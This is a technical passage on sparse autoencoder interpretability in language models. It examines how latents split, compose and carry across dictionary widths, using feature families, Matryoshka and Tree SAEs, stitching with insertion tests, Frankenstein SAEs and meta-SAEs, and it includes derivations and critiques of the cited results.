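The threshold limits how many unrelated parents a latent can have. The squares of its cosines with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at a threshold of $t$ it can have at most $1/t^2$ perpendicular parents. That is two parents at 0.7 and six at 0.4, the threshold Leask and colleagues used for Gemma Scope. A latent mixing three narrow directions equally has no parent at 0.7, whichever linking rule the researcher uses. Lowering the threshold would recover the missing links but also admit weaker ones and merge more families into connected groups.

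A second parent is useful to record because it may indicate a composed latent, but it may also mean that the two parents overlap or that one of the links is wrong. A linking rule can keep both links, but it can't determine which of these explanations is correct.

### Family trees within one dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues also build "feature families", separate from their trace across widths. They build each family from activations in a single dictionary instead of from decoder directions. A family shows which general and specific latents coexist at one width, but not what a narrower dictionary's latents became in a wider one.

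One method starts with latents whose firings can be predicted well from explanations written by a language model. It then keeps pairs of these latents if the number of times both fire is more than a tenth of one latent's total firings.

They then build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents without loops and with the highest possible total link weight. Each link points from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. They collect families by following the links from latents that have no incoming link. They then remove the parents, rebuild the tree to look for smaller families, and repeat, for three iterations in all. They keep only one of any two families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

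The spanning tree cannot contain loops, so it removes some second parents, but not all of them. If a specific latent has two general parents that are connected to each other, the three links form a loop, and the method must drop the weakest. If the parents have no other connection, both links can remain, and the specific latent belongs to two families.

To evaluate the families, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each one and predict which abstracts would activate its members. They measured the accuracy with F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) and with the correlation between predictions and actual activations. These are the medians, with the share of latents that belong to a family scoring at least 0.8 on both measures:

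| Field | k | Width | Family size | F1 | Correlation | Parent–child ratio | Latents in a high-scoring family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 | 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 32 | 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 16 | 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 32 | 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 30% |
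| Machine learning | 64 | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 41% |

The parent–child ratio divides how often children fire with their parent by how often they fire with one another. A hierarchy should produce a high ratio, since every child fires with the parent but siblings mostly fire on different abstracts. In astrophysics, the ratio is between about 7 and 12. In the widest machine-learning dictionary, it is only 1.22, so siblings fire together almost as often as they fire with their parent.

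Even a high parent–child ratio can arise without a hierarchy. If latents fired independently, a parent ten times as common as each child would fire with each child ten times as often as two siblings fired together, giving a ratio of 10. Comparing latents within and between families helps, because those in the same family fired together 1.8 to 8.4 times as much as those in different families. Still, O'Neill and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation, 0.22, between a family's parent–child ratio and its interpretability. They describe the low-scoring families as mostly spurious.

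Peng and colleagues extract a much larger hierarchy from their Gemini dictionary of 131,072 latents. Their conditions on containment, lift and firing frequency yield 154,316 pairs in which one latent appears to be an ancestor of another. Many of these pairs skip a generation. If Food contains Cheese and Cheese contains Cheddar, they remove the direct link from Food to Cheddar. The remaining 114,762 parent–child pairs form chains such as Food to Potatoes to Hash browns, and Music to Jazz to John Coltrane.

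This method can keep multiple parents for a latent, unlike a spanning tree. Latents have about 0.88 parents on average, so many have none. Some of the remaining parent-child pairs may still skip a generation, because the method removes a shortcut only if both intermediate links pass every condition.

The pairs counted are activation patterns that meet the conditions, not confirmed concept hierarchies. Peng and colleagues inspected example texts and selected interpretable branches for their two illustrated hierarchies, each with 33 latents. They warn that the automatically generated labels are interpretations. Even among these selected latents, "Nasi goreng" and "Fried rice" both have Yangzhou fried rice and nasi goreng pattaya in their examples, so the labels suggest a sharper division than the texts do.

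A tree within one dictionary can also miss splits that a trace across widths is meant to find. If separate latents for commas and full stops have completely replaced a punctuation latent, the wide dictionary contains no parent to link them to. A parent and child in the wide dictionary may also both have close counterparts in the narrow one, in which case the increase in width did not create the child. The two methods are more informative together. If a wide parent matches a narrow latent but its child has no close match in the narrow dictionary, the child may have been added to that family at the larger width.

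### Building links into training

Instead of matching separate dictionaries, a researcher can train several widths inside one SAE. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first $m$ of them must reconstruct the activation vector by themselves for each width $m$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{M}$. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

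$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - b^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)d_i \right\|^2$$

On Gemma 2 2B, the widths are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The earliest latents contribute to all five reconstructions, which pushes them towards general concepts. Later latents contribute only to the wider reconstructions and can represent more specific ones.

Latent 100 in the narrowest part is also latent 100 in every wider part, with the same decoder direction and activations, so the persistent links are fixed in advance and need no matching. But this makes the persistence rate 100% by construction, so it doesn't measure how stable the concepts are. The ordering also doesn't identify parents. If latent 5,000 represents commas, a researcher still has to compare it with the first 2,048 latents to find out whether one of them represents punctuation.

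Bussmann and colleagues also built an interactive tool that traces latents across their ordinary SAEs for children's stories. In these SAEs, the latent for female words stops firing on "Lily" as the width grows. A Matryoshka SAE of 25,000 latents adds separate latents for Lily and Sue, but the general latent keeps its full coverage, so the trace shows child latents appearing alongside their parent without taking over part of its inputs.

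On Gemma, the same Matryoshka training reduces absorption. Bussmann and colleagues report that, at an L0 of 40, latents that detect a word's first letter have an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needs an average of one latent per letter, while the ordinary one needs three.

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less well than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance rather than 72% at the same L0, and training it with five nested widths takes about 50% longer. Its nested parts also differ from separate SAEs with matched sparsity. In Bussmann and colleagues' implementation, BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary, so only some of the 40 latents active on an average token are among the first 2,048.

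Fixed links within one SAE don't make its latents reproducible in another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that the same valuable latents will be reused across training runs or sparsity levels. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular parent therefore still needs to match it across seeds. Peng and colleagues also question how necessary nested training is, since their theory predicts that a sufficiently wide ordinary SAE with suitable sparsity will recover both general and specific features.

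*Tree SAE* goes further and fixes the parent of each latent as well. It arranges latents in layers and assigns each one either a single parent in an earlier layer or no parent at all. A latent with a parent can be active only when that parent is active:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Containment is always 1 for an assigned pair. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss trains each successive set of layers to reconstruct the input, so the parent supplies a useful approximation and the child improves it.

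The assignments can change during training. At intervals, the algorithm adds up the loss on inputs where each parent is active and uses the totals to decide how many children each parent should have. It allocates children one at a time, each to the parent with the most loss per child, counting the new one. Suppose there are three children to allocate and two parents with losses of 9 and 4. The first parent gets the first two children, because 9 and then 9/2 = 4.5 are greater than 4. The second parent gets the third child, because 4 is greater than 9/3 = 3. The algorithm then moves latents that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to match these numbers. The allocation is based on where more latents could reduce the error, without regard to what any latent means.

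Forced containment alone would allow meaningless families. In one of the trained SAEs, a latent active on 20% of tokens had no recognisable meaning, yet most of the less common latents that could be interpreted were active only when it was. *Tree SAE* therefore also tests direction. For each candidate child, it trains a simple linear classifier to recognise the inputs on which the child is active, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction of the child's concept. The parent and child pass if both of their decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary closest to that concept direction. The latent active on 20% of tokens failed this test with all ten of the supposed children examined.

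On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, a larger share of the candidate pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs (another design meant to learn hierarchies). Within the Tree SAEs, the assigned links passed slightly more often than links found by comparing activations. The comparison somewhat favours Tree SAEs, because their training encourages the properties the test measures. *Tree SAE* includes a proof that the combination of gating and loss should align parents with their children's concepts, but some assigned pairs still fail.

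The fixed structure also leaves Tree SAEs with more inactive latents than the other designs, a problem that reassignment reduces but does not eliminate. Because each latent has only one parent, a "blue square" latent can belong under "blue" or "square" but not both. If it belongs under "blue" and "blue" fails to fire on a blue square, neither "blue square" nor any other latent below "blue" can fire.

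## Stitching latents from one dictionary into another

Similarity scores relate a latent from the wide SAE to its neighbours in the narrow dictionary, but they can't show whether it adds information. A latent with low cosine similarity may be novel, or it may be one of many that a single narrow latent split into. Stitching checks this more directly by inserting the wide latent into the narrow SAE and measuring whether the reconstruction error (MSE) falls or rises.

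Bussmann and Leask introduced the method in a 2024 forum post, *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes*, and Leask and colleagues developed it in their 2025 paper. They took the name from model stitching, which joins layers of one neural network to layers of another to test whether their representations are compatible. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use the word in that older sense in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, where they fit an affine map (a matrix and an offset) between the residual streams of two language models and use it to transfer SAE weights from one to the other. Stitching two SAEs trained at the same site needs no map, because both dictionaries already write into the same space.

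### The procedure

Let $N$ be the set of narrow latents in the stitched SAE and $W$ the set of wide ones. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_n + (1-\alpha)\, b_w + \sum_{j \in N} g_j(x)\, n_j + \sum_{i \in W} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $g_j$ and $f_i$ are activations, $n_j$ and $w_i$ are decoder directions, and $b_n$ and $b_w$ are the decoder biases of the two SAEs. The weight $\alpha = |N|/(|N|+|W|)$ is the share of latents that come from the narrow dictionary. Every latent keeps its own encoder, so its activation on any given input doesn't change. With TopK SAEs, this holds only if each SAE selects its $k$ active latents before stitching.

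The decoder bias has little effect on MSE in practice, although in principle its effect could be mistaken for that of the inserted latent. Inserting one latent into a dictionary of 768 gives $\alpha = 768/769$, so the bias barely changes. Leask and colleagues also found that the biases of their GPT-2 SAEs have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9970 and differ in length by less than 0.1%. At a cosine similarity of 0.9970, the difference between two biases can still be nearly 8% as long as the biases themselves, but swapping whole biases between SAEs had a negligible effect on MSE.

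The full procedure has four steps:

1. Insert each wide latent into the narrow SAE on its own and record the change in MSE.
2. Find each wide latent's highest decoder cosine to any narrow latent, and set a threshold near the point where most latents go from lowering MSE to raising it.
3. Add all the latents below the threshold, which Leask and colleagues label novel.
4. Swap the others, the reconstruction latents, in connected groups. Each swap removes a group's narrow latents and inserts its wide ones.

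The swaps are necessary because a reconstruction latent usually duplicates something the narrow SAE already contains, and keeping both versions would make the stitched SAE add the same content twice. A narrow latent with no partner above the threshold isn't part of any swap, so anyone repeating the procedure also has to decide when to delete it.

Leask and colleagues use the cosine in steps 2 to 4 because testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation.

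### What the insertion test measures

Leask and colleagues present the test as empirical. The derivation here, which is not theirs, explains where the threshold should fall and which latents the test will misjudge.

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, the part of the activation vector that the narrow SAE fails to reconstruct. Inserting a latent with activation $f$ and direction $d$ changes the residual to $e - f d$. The average squared error therefore changes by

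$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\|d\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(d\cdot e)]$$

The first term is the energy the latent adds. The second is large when the latent fires on inputs where the residual points along $d$. If $q$ is the fraction of the latent's contribution that the narrow SAE was missing, then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\|d\|^2\,(1-2q), \qquad q = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,(d\cdot e)]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\|d\|^2}$$

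The error falls only when $q$ exceeds one half. If only 40% of what a latent contributes is missing from the reconstruction, adding the latent increases the error, because it fills in the missing 40% but overshoots by 60%.

Now suppose the latent is a true child. In the geometric model of a split, its direction is $p + a\,r$, with perpendicular unit vectors $p$ for the parent and $r$ for the child's specific part. If the child's concept is present at strength one and the narrow SAE already reconstructs $p$ perfectly, the residual is $a\,r$. Then $\|d\|^2 = 1 + a^2$ and $d \cdot e = a^2$, so

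$$\Delta = (1 + a^2) - 2a^2 = 1 - a^2$$

| $a$ | Cosine to parent | Change in squared error | Label from insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | +0.75 | reconstruction |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | borderline |
| 2 | 0.45 | −3 | novel |

A true child counts as novel once $a$ exceeds 1, which is when its cosine to the parent falls below $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. Bussmann and Leask chose a threshold of 0.7, which they call somewhat arbitrary. They note that most latents switch from lowering MSE to raising it at around this value, and that it is close to $1/\sqrt{2}$, where two vectors become more aligned than orthogonal. The derivation connects these two observations, because a narrow latent at cosine $s$ can supply at most $s^2$ of the wide latent's squared length, which is half when $s = 1/\sqrt{2}$.

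Agreement between the cosine and the insertion test is weak evidence that either one identifies new concepts, because both respond to how much of a direction the narrow dictionary lacks. A comma latent with $a = 2$ would count as novel under both tests, although it is a child of the punctuation latent.

### When the parent is not exactly $p$

The narrow latent is often closer to the average of its children than to $p$ alone. Bussmann and Leask give a real example in the discussion below their post. The GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents has one weekday latent, the dictionary of 49,152 has latents for individual days, and the weekday latent seems close to the average of the day latents.

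If a parent is the average of $k$ equally common children with perpendicular specific parts, it already supplies a little of each child's specific part, and the change in error becomes

$$\Delta = 1 - a^2\left(1 - \frac{2}{k}\right)$$

With eleven children, a child lowers the error once $a$ exceeds 1.11, but with two, $\Delta$ is always 1, so neither child can be classified as novel, however different they are. This matters when comparing dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, where one might expect each latent in the smaller dictionary to split in two, because such splits would produce no novel latents.

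Uneven splits can produce them. If one child is much more common than the other, the narrow latent points in almost the same direction as the common child. The rare child's cosine with the narrow latent is then $1/(1+a^2)$, which falls below 0.707 once $a$ exceeds 0.64.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) provides evidence that narrow latents absorb parts of concepts that have no latent of their own. The researchers started with an SAE of 8,192 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for 250 million tokens. They added one latent, then trained both the original and the extended SAE for another 250 million tokens. The new latent learned to fire on CSS stylesheets in web pages. The direction that moved furthest away from the new latent's was that of an existing latent that fires on HTML link tags, which can link to stylesheets. The link latent had apparently included part of the stylesheet direction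 until there was a separate latent for it.

Stitching keeps the narrow latents frozen, so after a child is inserted, the link latent would still supply the part of the reconstruction that the two share, and the stitched SAE would count that part twice. The test can therefore underestimate how useful the child would be in a dictionary that had adjusted to it.

### Results for 768 and 1,536 latents

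Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 latents into the SAE of 768 separately:

| Highest cosine to a narrow latent | MSE falls | MSE rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

A low cosine reliably indicates that inserting a latent will lower the error, as it did for 96% of latents at or below the threshold. Because 32% of latents above the threshold also lowered the error, a high cosine is a much less reliable sign that a latent won't help. Overall, the cosine label agrees with the insertion result for 80% of latents.

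Leask and colleagues also plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well the cosine predicts whether a latent raises or lowers the MSE as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that lowers the error has a lower cosine than one that raises it. It is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. They don't state the area in the text, but the counts above fix one point on the curve for this pair of dictionaries. A threshold of 0.7 correctly includes 69% of the latents that lower the error and wrongly includes 4.6% of those that raise it. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.82. Any ROC curve through the point has an area between 0.66 and 0.99, so the cosine is a useful predictor, but the counts alone can't establish how useful.

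The share of novel latents depends on the definition. In the introduction to their post, Bussmann and Leask put it at about 35%, without naming a pair of dictionaries. The 657 latents in their table are 43% of 1,536. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Leask and colleagues describe novel latents as those that improve performance when added, which would give 909 latents, or 59%. Their glossary instead defines novel latents by the cosine threshold, which gives 43% again. Most of their later results use the threshold definition, so 43% is the figure to cite for this pair.

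Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the narrow SAE's MSE by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The wide SAE's MSE is 2.22, so the novel latents close roughly half the gap, even though the stitched SAE has 1,425 latents, nearly as many as the wide one. Closing the rest depends on also replacing the old latents.

The combined effect of several latents is not the sum of their separate effects. For a set of inserted latents, the change in squared error is

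$$\Delta_{\text{set}} = \sum_i \Delta_i + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The second sum is positive when latents with similar directions fire together. Two latents that each lower the error when added alone can then raise it when added together, because they supply the same missing content twice. This is mostly not a problem for latents for different weekdays, because they rarely fire on the same token.

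### Where cosine and insertion disagree

The 281 latents that lowered the error despite a high cosine may have matches in the narrow dictionary that point in the right direction but don't fire on the right inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can share a direction and never fire together. If the narrow latent is silent wherever the wide one fires, and nothing else supplies the direction, the narrow reconstruction is missing the wide latent's whole contribution. Then $q = 1$, and stitching in the wide latent lowers the error even at a cosine of 1. A low containment would indicate this case.

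Shrinkage could produce the same result. The L1 penalty in the GPT-2 SAEs shrinks activations, so the narrow SAE under-reconstructs even the concepts it has. If both SAEs supply only 80% of the correct strength, the residual is $0.2p + a\,r$, and the change in error is $0.32 - 0.96a^2$, which is negative once $a$ exceeds 0.58. The cosine at which the change in error crosses zero therefore rises from 0.71 to 0.87. Some of the 281 latents may only be compensating for a parent latent that fires too weakly.

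Only 29 latents showed the opposite disagreement, with a low cosine but an increase in error when inserted. Several narrow latents may together supply such a latent's direction. For example, the cosine threshold would label an equal mixture of three perpendicular concepts as novel. If the narrow SAE already reconstructs all three concepts, the residual is zero and inserting the latent raises the error, so the insertion test correctly classifies the latent as not novel.

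The "make sure" latent is not such a case. Bussmann and Leask list its three nearest narrow latents, which respond to words such as "suggest" or "note" (cosine 0.352), "surely" or "no doubt" (0.301), and "protect" or "security" (0.299). If these three directions were perpendicular, together they could supply at most 30% of the latent's squared length. The rest would be missing unless other latents contributed, so inserting the "make sure" latent should help.

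A researcher can avoid many of these errors by using the insertion result for step 2. The formula for $\Delta$ makes it possible to test every latent individually in one pass over the text. On each input, the researcher computes the narrow SAE's residual and its dot product with the direction of every active wide latent, then adds up the two terms. Only combinations of latents are too numerous to test. Reporting $q$ as well as $\Delta$ would also help, because the sign of $\Delta$ gives a latent that is 51% missing the same label as one that is 99% missing, and the sign may be noise for a latent that fires on only a few tokens.

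### What a fall in error leaves open

Lower MSE is one of the two things the SAE's training loss rewards, so a reconstruction artefact that reduces the error will pass the insertion test just as a latent for a newly represented concept will. For example, a latent might improve the fit for a crowded region of activation space without corresponding to anything the language model distinguishes. The test separates missing content from duplicated content, but further evidence is needed to establish whether the missing content is a concept.

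A second seed would help to measure how often this happens. The seed baseline of Leask and colleagues relies on the cosine threshold. Researchers should also run a seed baseline for insertion, by inserting latents from one narrow SAE into another that differs only in seed. If many of these latents also lowered the MSE, a fall in MSE would be weak evidence that greater width was the cause.

MSE also weights errors in all directions equally, although the language model may be far more sensitive to some directions than others. An alternative is to insert a latent and measure how well the language model predicts the next token. Leask and colleagues report this measure for whole dictionaries. Compared with setting the layer's activations to zero, the SAE with 768 latents preserves 91.5% of the model's predictive performance, and the SAE with 1,536 preserves 94.2%. Applying the measure to individual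 latents would show which ones the language model can use, but it requires running the model again for each insertion.

### Gemma Scope and Pythia

Leask and colleagues repeated the insertion test with the Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Inserting a latent again tended to lower the error when its cosine was low and raise it when its cosine was high, but the switch came at a cosine of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. They used 0.4 as the threshold for this pair and could again move smoothly from the narrow SAE to the wide one.

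A single narrow latent at a cosine of 0.4 can supply only 16% of a wide latent's squared length, and insertion stops helping only at half. Something else must therefore contribute when inserting latents between 0.4 and 0.7 raises the error. Other narrow latents may supply the rest, since four perpendicular ones at 0.4 would cover 64%. This is plausible in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, which has many more directions to combine than one of 768. The wide latents may also fire on some inputs where the residual doesn't contain their direction, which would lower $q$ at any cosine. Shrinkage can't be the reason, because it raises the crossing point, and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs largely avoid it.

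A threshold chosen for one pair of dictionaries may therefore not work for another. At 0.7, many of the Gemma latents that raise the error would have counted as novel. Leask and colleagues chose both thresholds after exploring the insertion results, which partly explains the sharp contrast between the two groups. A fairer test would set the threshold on half of the wider dictionary's latents and measure its accuracy on the other half.

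Bussmann and Leask report similar results for two SAEs, with 8,192 and 16,384 latents, on layer 3 of Pythia-410M. They had not tried the method on MLP or attention outputs, or on much larger models.

### Swapping groups of latents

After adding the novel latents, Leask and colleagues swapped the connected groups until only latents from the wider dictionary remained. They did this for four successive pairs, going from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. L0 increased as they added novel latents and decreased on average during the swaps.

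Their accounts of how the swaps affect MSE appear to conflict. They write in the main text that both steps improve reconstruction on average, but in the appendix that swaps generally increase MSE while almost always decreasing L0. Most individual swaps also raised MSE in the earlier post. In the workshop paper *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim of improvement, that error decreases monotonically over the whole transition.

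The errors before and after the swaps explain part of the conflict. Adding the novel latents to the 768-latent SAE brings MSE to about 2.45, and the transition ends at the wide SAE's 2.22, so the swaps and any deletions must lower the error by about 0.23 in total. Most swaps could still raise the error slightly if a few lower it a great deal, and those few could be among the outliers that the appendix plot omits.

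The order of the steps may also matter, because the wide latents were trained together. Inserting a group of them into an otherwise narrow SAE may raise the error, but inserting the same group later, once the latents it was trained with are in place, may lower it. The error can therefore fall on average along the path even if most swaps raise it when tested in isolation. The averages don't establish that the error falls monotonically, which would require every step along the path to lower it.

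Replacing the narrow SAE's latents with reconstruction latents lowers L0. The 768-latent SAE has an L0 of 35.2, and adding the 657 novel latents raises it to 53.1, so the novel latents account for about 18 active latents per token. The complete wide SAE has an L0 of 39.5, which leaves between 21 and 22 for its 879 reconstruction latents, compared with 35.2 for the narrow latents they replace. This fits Bussmann and Leask's description, in which novel latents mostly reduce the reconstruction part of the loss and reconstruction latents mostly reduce the sparsity part.

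A fall in L0 doesn't identify splits. A group may contain a parent and its children, two versions of the same latent, or a composed latent and its components. Swapping a punctuation latent for separate comma and full-stop latents may not reduce L0, because one latent is active on each punctuation mark before and after the swap. Swapping "blue" and "square" for "blue square" does reduce it. A large fall in L0 is therefore a reason to look for composition rather than assume that a parent has split.

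### Frankenstein SAEs

Bussmann and Leask also combined novel latents from several dictionaries into what they call Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the 768-latent dictionary and went through the wider ones in order, adding every latent whose cosine similarity with each latent collected so far was below 0.7. They then retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens, leaving the encoders unchanged. Without retraining, performance began to degrade as they added latents from too many dictionaries, because latents can overlap considerably in direction even when their cosine similarity is below 0.7. The second sum in the formula for $\Delta_{\text{set}}$ describes this overlap.

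| Widest dictionary included | Latents collected | Newly added, out of those considered | L0 | L0 of the widest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,425 | 657 of 1,536 (43%) | 53.1 | 39.5 |
| 12,288 | 10,485 | 9,060 of 21,504 (42%) | 109.7 | 43.9 |
| 49,152 | 40,214 | 29,729 of 73,728 (40%) | – | 42.4 |

The third column, calculated from the reported totals, shows that the share of latents added barely shrinks as the collection grows, even though a larger collection gives each new latent more chances of a close match. The share should shrink more if wide dictionaries mostly divide up what narrower ones found. The collection may still be far from a complete inventory, or the widest dictionaries may contain many children distinctive enough to fall below 0.7, and cosine similarity can't distinguish between these explanations.

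With 40,214 latents, the Frankenstein SAE had a lower MSE than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. Building it didn't save much training, since the seven dictionaries it draws on have 97,536 latents between them. The gain also came with many more active latents. At 10,485 latents, L0 was two and a half times that of the ordinary dictionary of similar width. (In the text of the post, Bussmann and Leask compare the smallest Frankenstein SAE with an L0 of 35.0 for the 1,536-latent dictionary, but their own table lists 39.5.)

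Using more active latents lowers the error of almost any SAE, as Bussmann and Leask acknowledge. Peng and colleagues prove an idealised version of the trade-off between dictionary size and the number of active latents. If a model builds each representation from at most $K$ features on a fixed list, then under their conditions any shorter dictionary that describes the representations exactly needs at least $2K$ entries at a time. Real SAEs don't reconstruct representations exactly, so the theorem doesn't predict the figures in the table, but it shows why a small dictionary with a high L0 is not obviously better than a large one with a low L0.

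A reader of the post objected on these grounds, arguing that MSE and L0 should be judged together, by whether an SAE beats the best trade-off that ordinary training achieves. Bussmann and Leask agreed that this was fair. They doubted that stitching was a great way to improve the trade-off, but said tentative experiments suggested that a stitched SAE might be a good starting point for full retraining. They also questioned whether a low L0 is a goal in itself. They saw it mainly as a proxy for interpretability, which they said stitching preserves because every latent still fires on the same examples.

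The reply is reasonable for individual latents. Retraining changed most decoder directions only slightly, and even two latents whose cosine similarities to their originals fell to 0.73 and 0.74 kept similar interpretations. The reply is less convincing for explaining a whole activation vector, which would require reading roughly 110 latents per token instead of 44. A fair comparison would use an ordinary SAE of about 10,485 latents, trained with a weaker penalty so that its L0 also reached 110. Without that comparison, the low MSE of Frankenstein SAEs is not evidence that novel latents are better than those an ordinary SAE would learn at the same sparsity.

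### Related methods since 2024

Two later methods also build a dictionary from complementary pieces, but they do so during training. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several SAEs by bagging, which averages separately trained models, or by boosting, which trains each new model on the errors left by the earlier ones. The paper includes a proof that combining the reconstructions is equivalent to combining the dictionaries. Boosting uses the residual $e$ from the insertion test as training data, so it needs no cosine threshold to find what earlier SAEs missed. The later SAEs' latents may still be hard to interpret as parents or children, since a residual can contain the specific part of a child without the part it shares with its parent.

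Bussmann and Leask had suggested choosing latents by their marginal effect, given those already in the dictionary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) build a similar requirement into training in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. Their ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka design by treating every latent as the end of a nested dictionary. The first 100 latents are trained to reconstruct the input as well as they can, as are the first 101, and so on. Each latent is useful to the extent that it reduces the error left by those before it, much as in an insertion test.

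On artificial data with 100 known directions, the ordered SAE's latents had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true directions they were matched to, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. Wang and colleagues then trained ordered SAEs of 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with several seeds. The early latents were more reproducible than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen nested widths, but the advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Ordering therefore improved consistency only at the start of the dictionary, and the children in a split are more likely to come later.

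## Telling a split from a composed latent, absorption and other effects of training

Different effects of training can give a wide latent the same matching scores. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 to its nearest match in the narrower SAE could be a true child, a mixture of four older concepts, or a latent distorted because its SAE has too few active latents. To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs to know why training produces each one and which measurement would distinguish them.

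### Composed latents

The training loss penalizes every activation but not the number of latents. An SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by replacing two active latents with one, as in the "blue square" example from Leask and colleagues. Covering every combination this way takes more latents. Three colours and three shapes need nine composed latents instead of six separate ones, and ten of each need 100 instead of 20. Composed latents should therefore be more common in wide dictionaries, where children also appear.

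Suppose a latent combines $n$ perpendicular unit directions $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in equal parts. Its decoder direction is $d = (e_1 + \dots + e_n)/\sqrt{n}$, so its cosine to each part is

$$\cos(d, e_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a latent is composed of three orthogonal parts in equal proportion, its cosine similarity with each part is 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 labels it novel even though the narrow dictionary has all of its content.

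Inserting the latent into the narrow SAE corrects this mistake because the error rises, but the test can fail when a composed latent also contains something new. If the narrow dictionary lacks one of a latent's three equal parts, only a third of the latent's contribution is missing, so insertion still raises the error and the new concept goes unnoticed.

Checking a latent's candidate parents against each other for containment separates a possible composition from a chain of ancestors. "Blue square" fires only where the narrow "blue" and "square" latents both fire, so its containment is 1 in each. A labrador latent could also have a containment of 1 in both "dog" and "animal", but "dog" is nested in "animal", whereas "blue" and "square" overlap only partly.

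A latent with several unrelated parents may be a composition, but a real concept can have several unrelated parents too. An Einstein latent might fire only where latents for scientists and for Germany fire, yet a language model stores facts about Einstein that don't follow from those two descriptions. The parents alone therefore don't show whether the latent has content of its own.

### Decomposing latents with a meta-SAE

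Leask and colleagues tried to answer this question with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a language model's activations. Each decoder direction is one training example, and the meta-SAE reconstructs it as a sum of a few directions from a smaller dictionary of *meta-latents*.

They trained a BatchTopK meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active on each direction. Since 49,152 examples is very few for training an SAE, they went through the set 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

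Many of the decompositions are easy to interpret. The Einstein latent breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The Android latent has them for mobile phones and operating systems, but also for Californian cities.

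Leask and colleagues tested the descriptions by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent. The model had to pick that latent's explanation from five, the other four belonging to random latents. It was right for 73% of 1,000 sampled latents, compared with 20% for guessing, so the meta-latents clearly carry information about the latents they describe. However, the test doesn't distinguish a parent from a set of components, because the description "dogs" is enough to tell a labrador latent from four random alternatives.

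The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents) trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are compositions of latents from narrower ones. But ordinary splitting would produce much the same result, since a child's direction contains its parent's, and the parent is in the narrower dictionary.

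The two readings differ in how they account for the 44.5% of the variance that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained. If a latent were only a mixture of four or fewer concepts in the meta-dictionary, a good meta-SAE would explain almost all of its direction. In the geometric model of a split, the parent accounts for $1/(1+a^2)$ of a child's squared length, which equals 55% when $a$ is about 0.9. A dictionary of only ordinary children could therefore produce the reported figure. So could a mixture of fully composed latents and entirely new ones, or compositions with more parts than the meta-SAE could use. Chance alignment does not account for the explained 55.5%, because four directions chosen from 2,304 fixed random ones would explain only about 6% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Trained directions would do somewhat better, but probably not nine times better.

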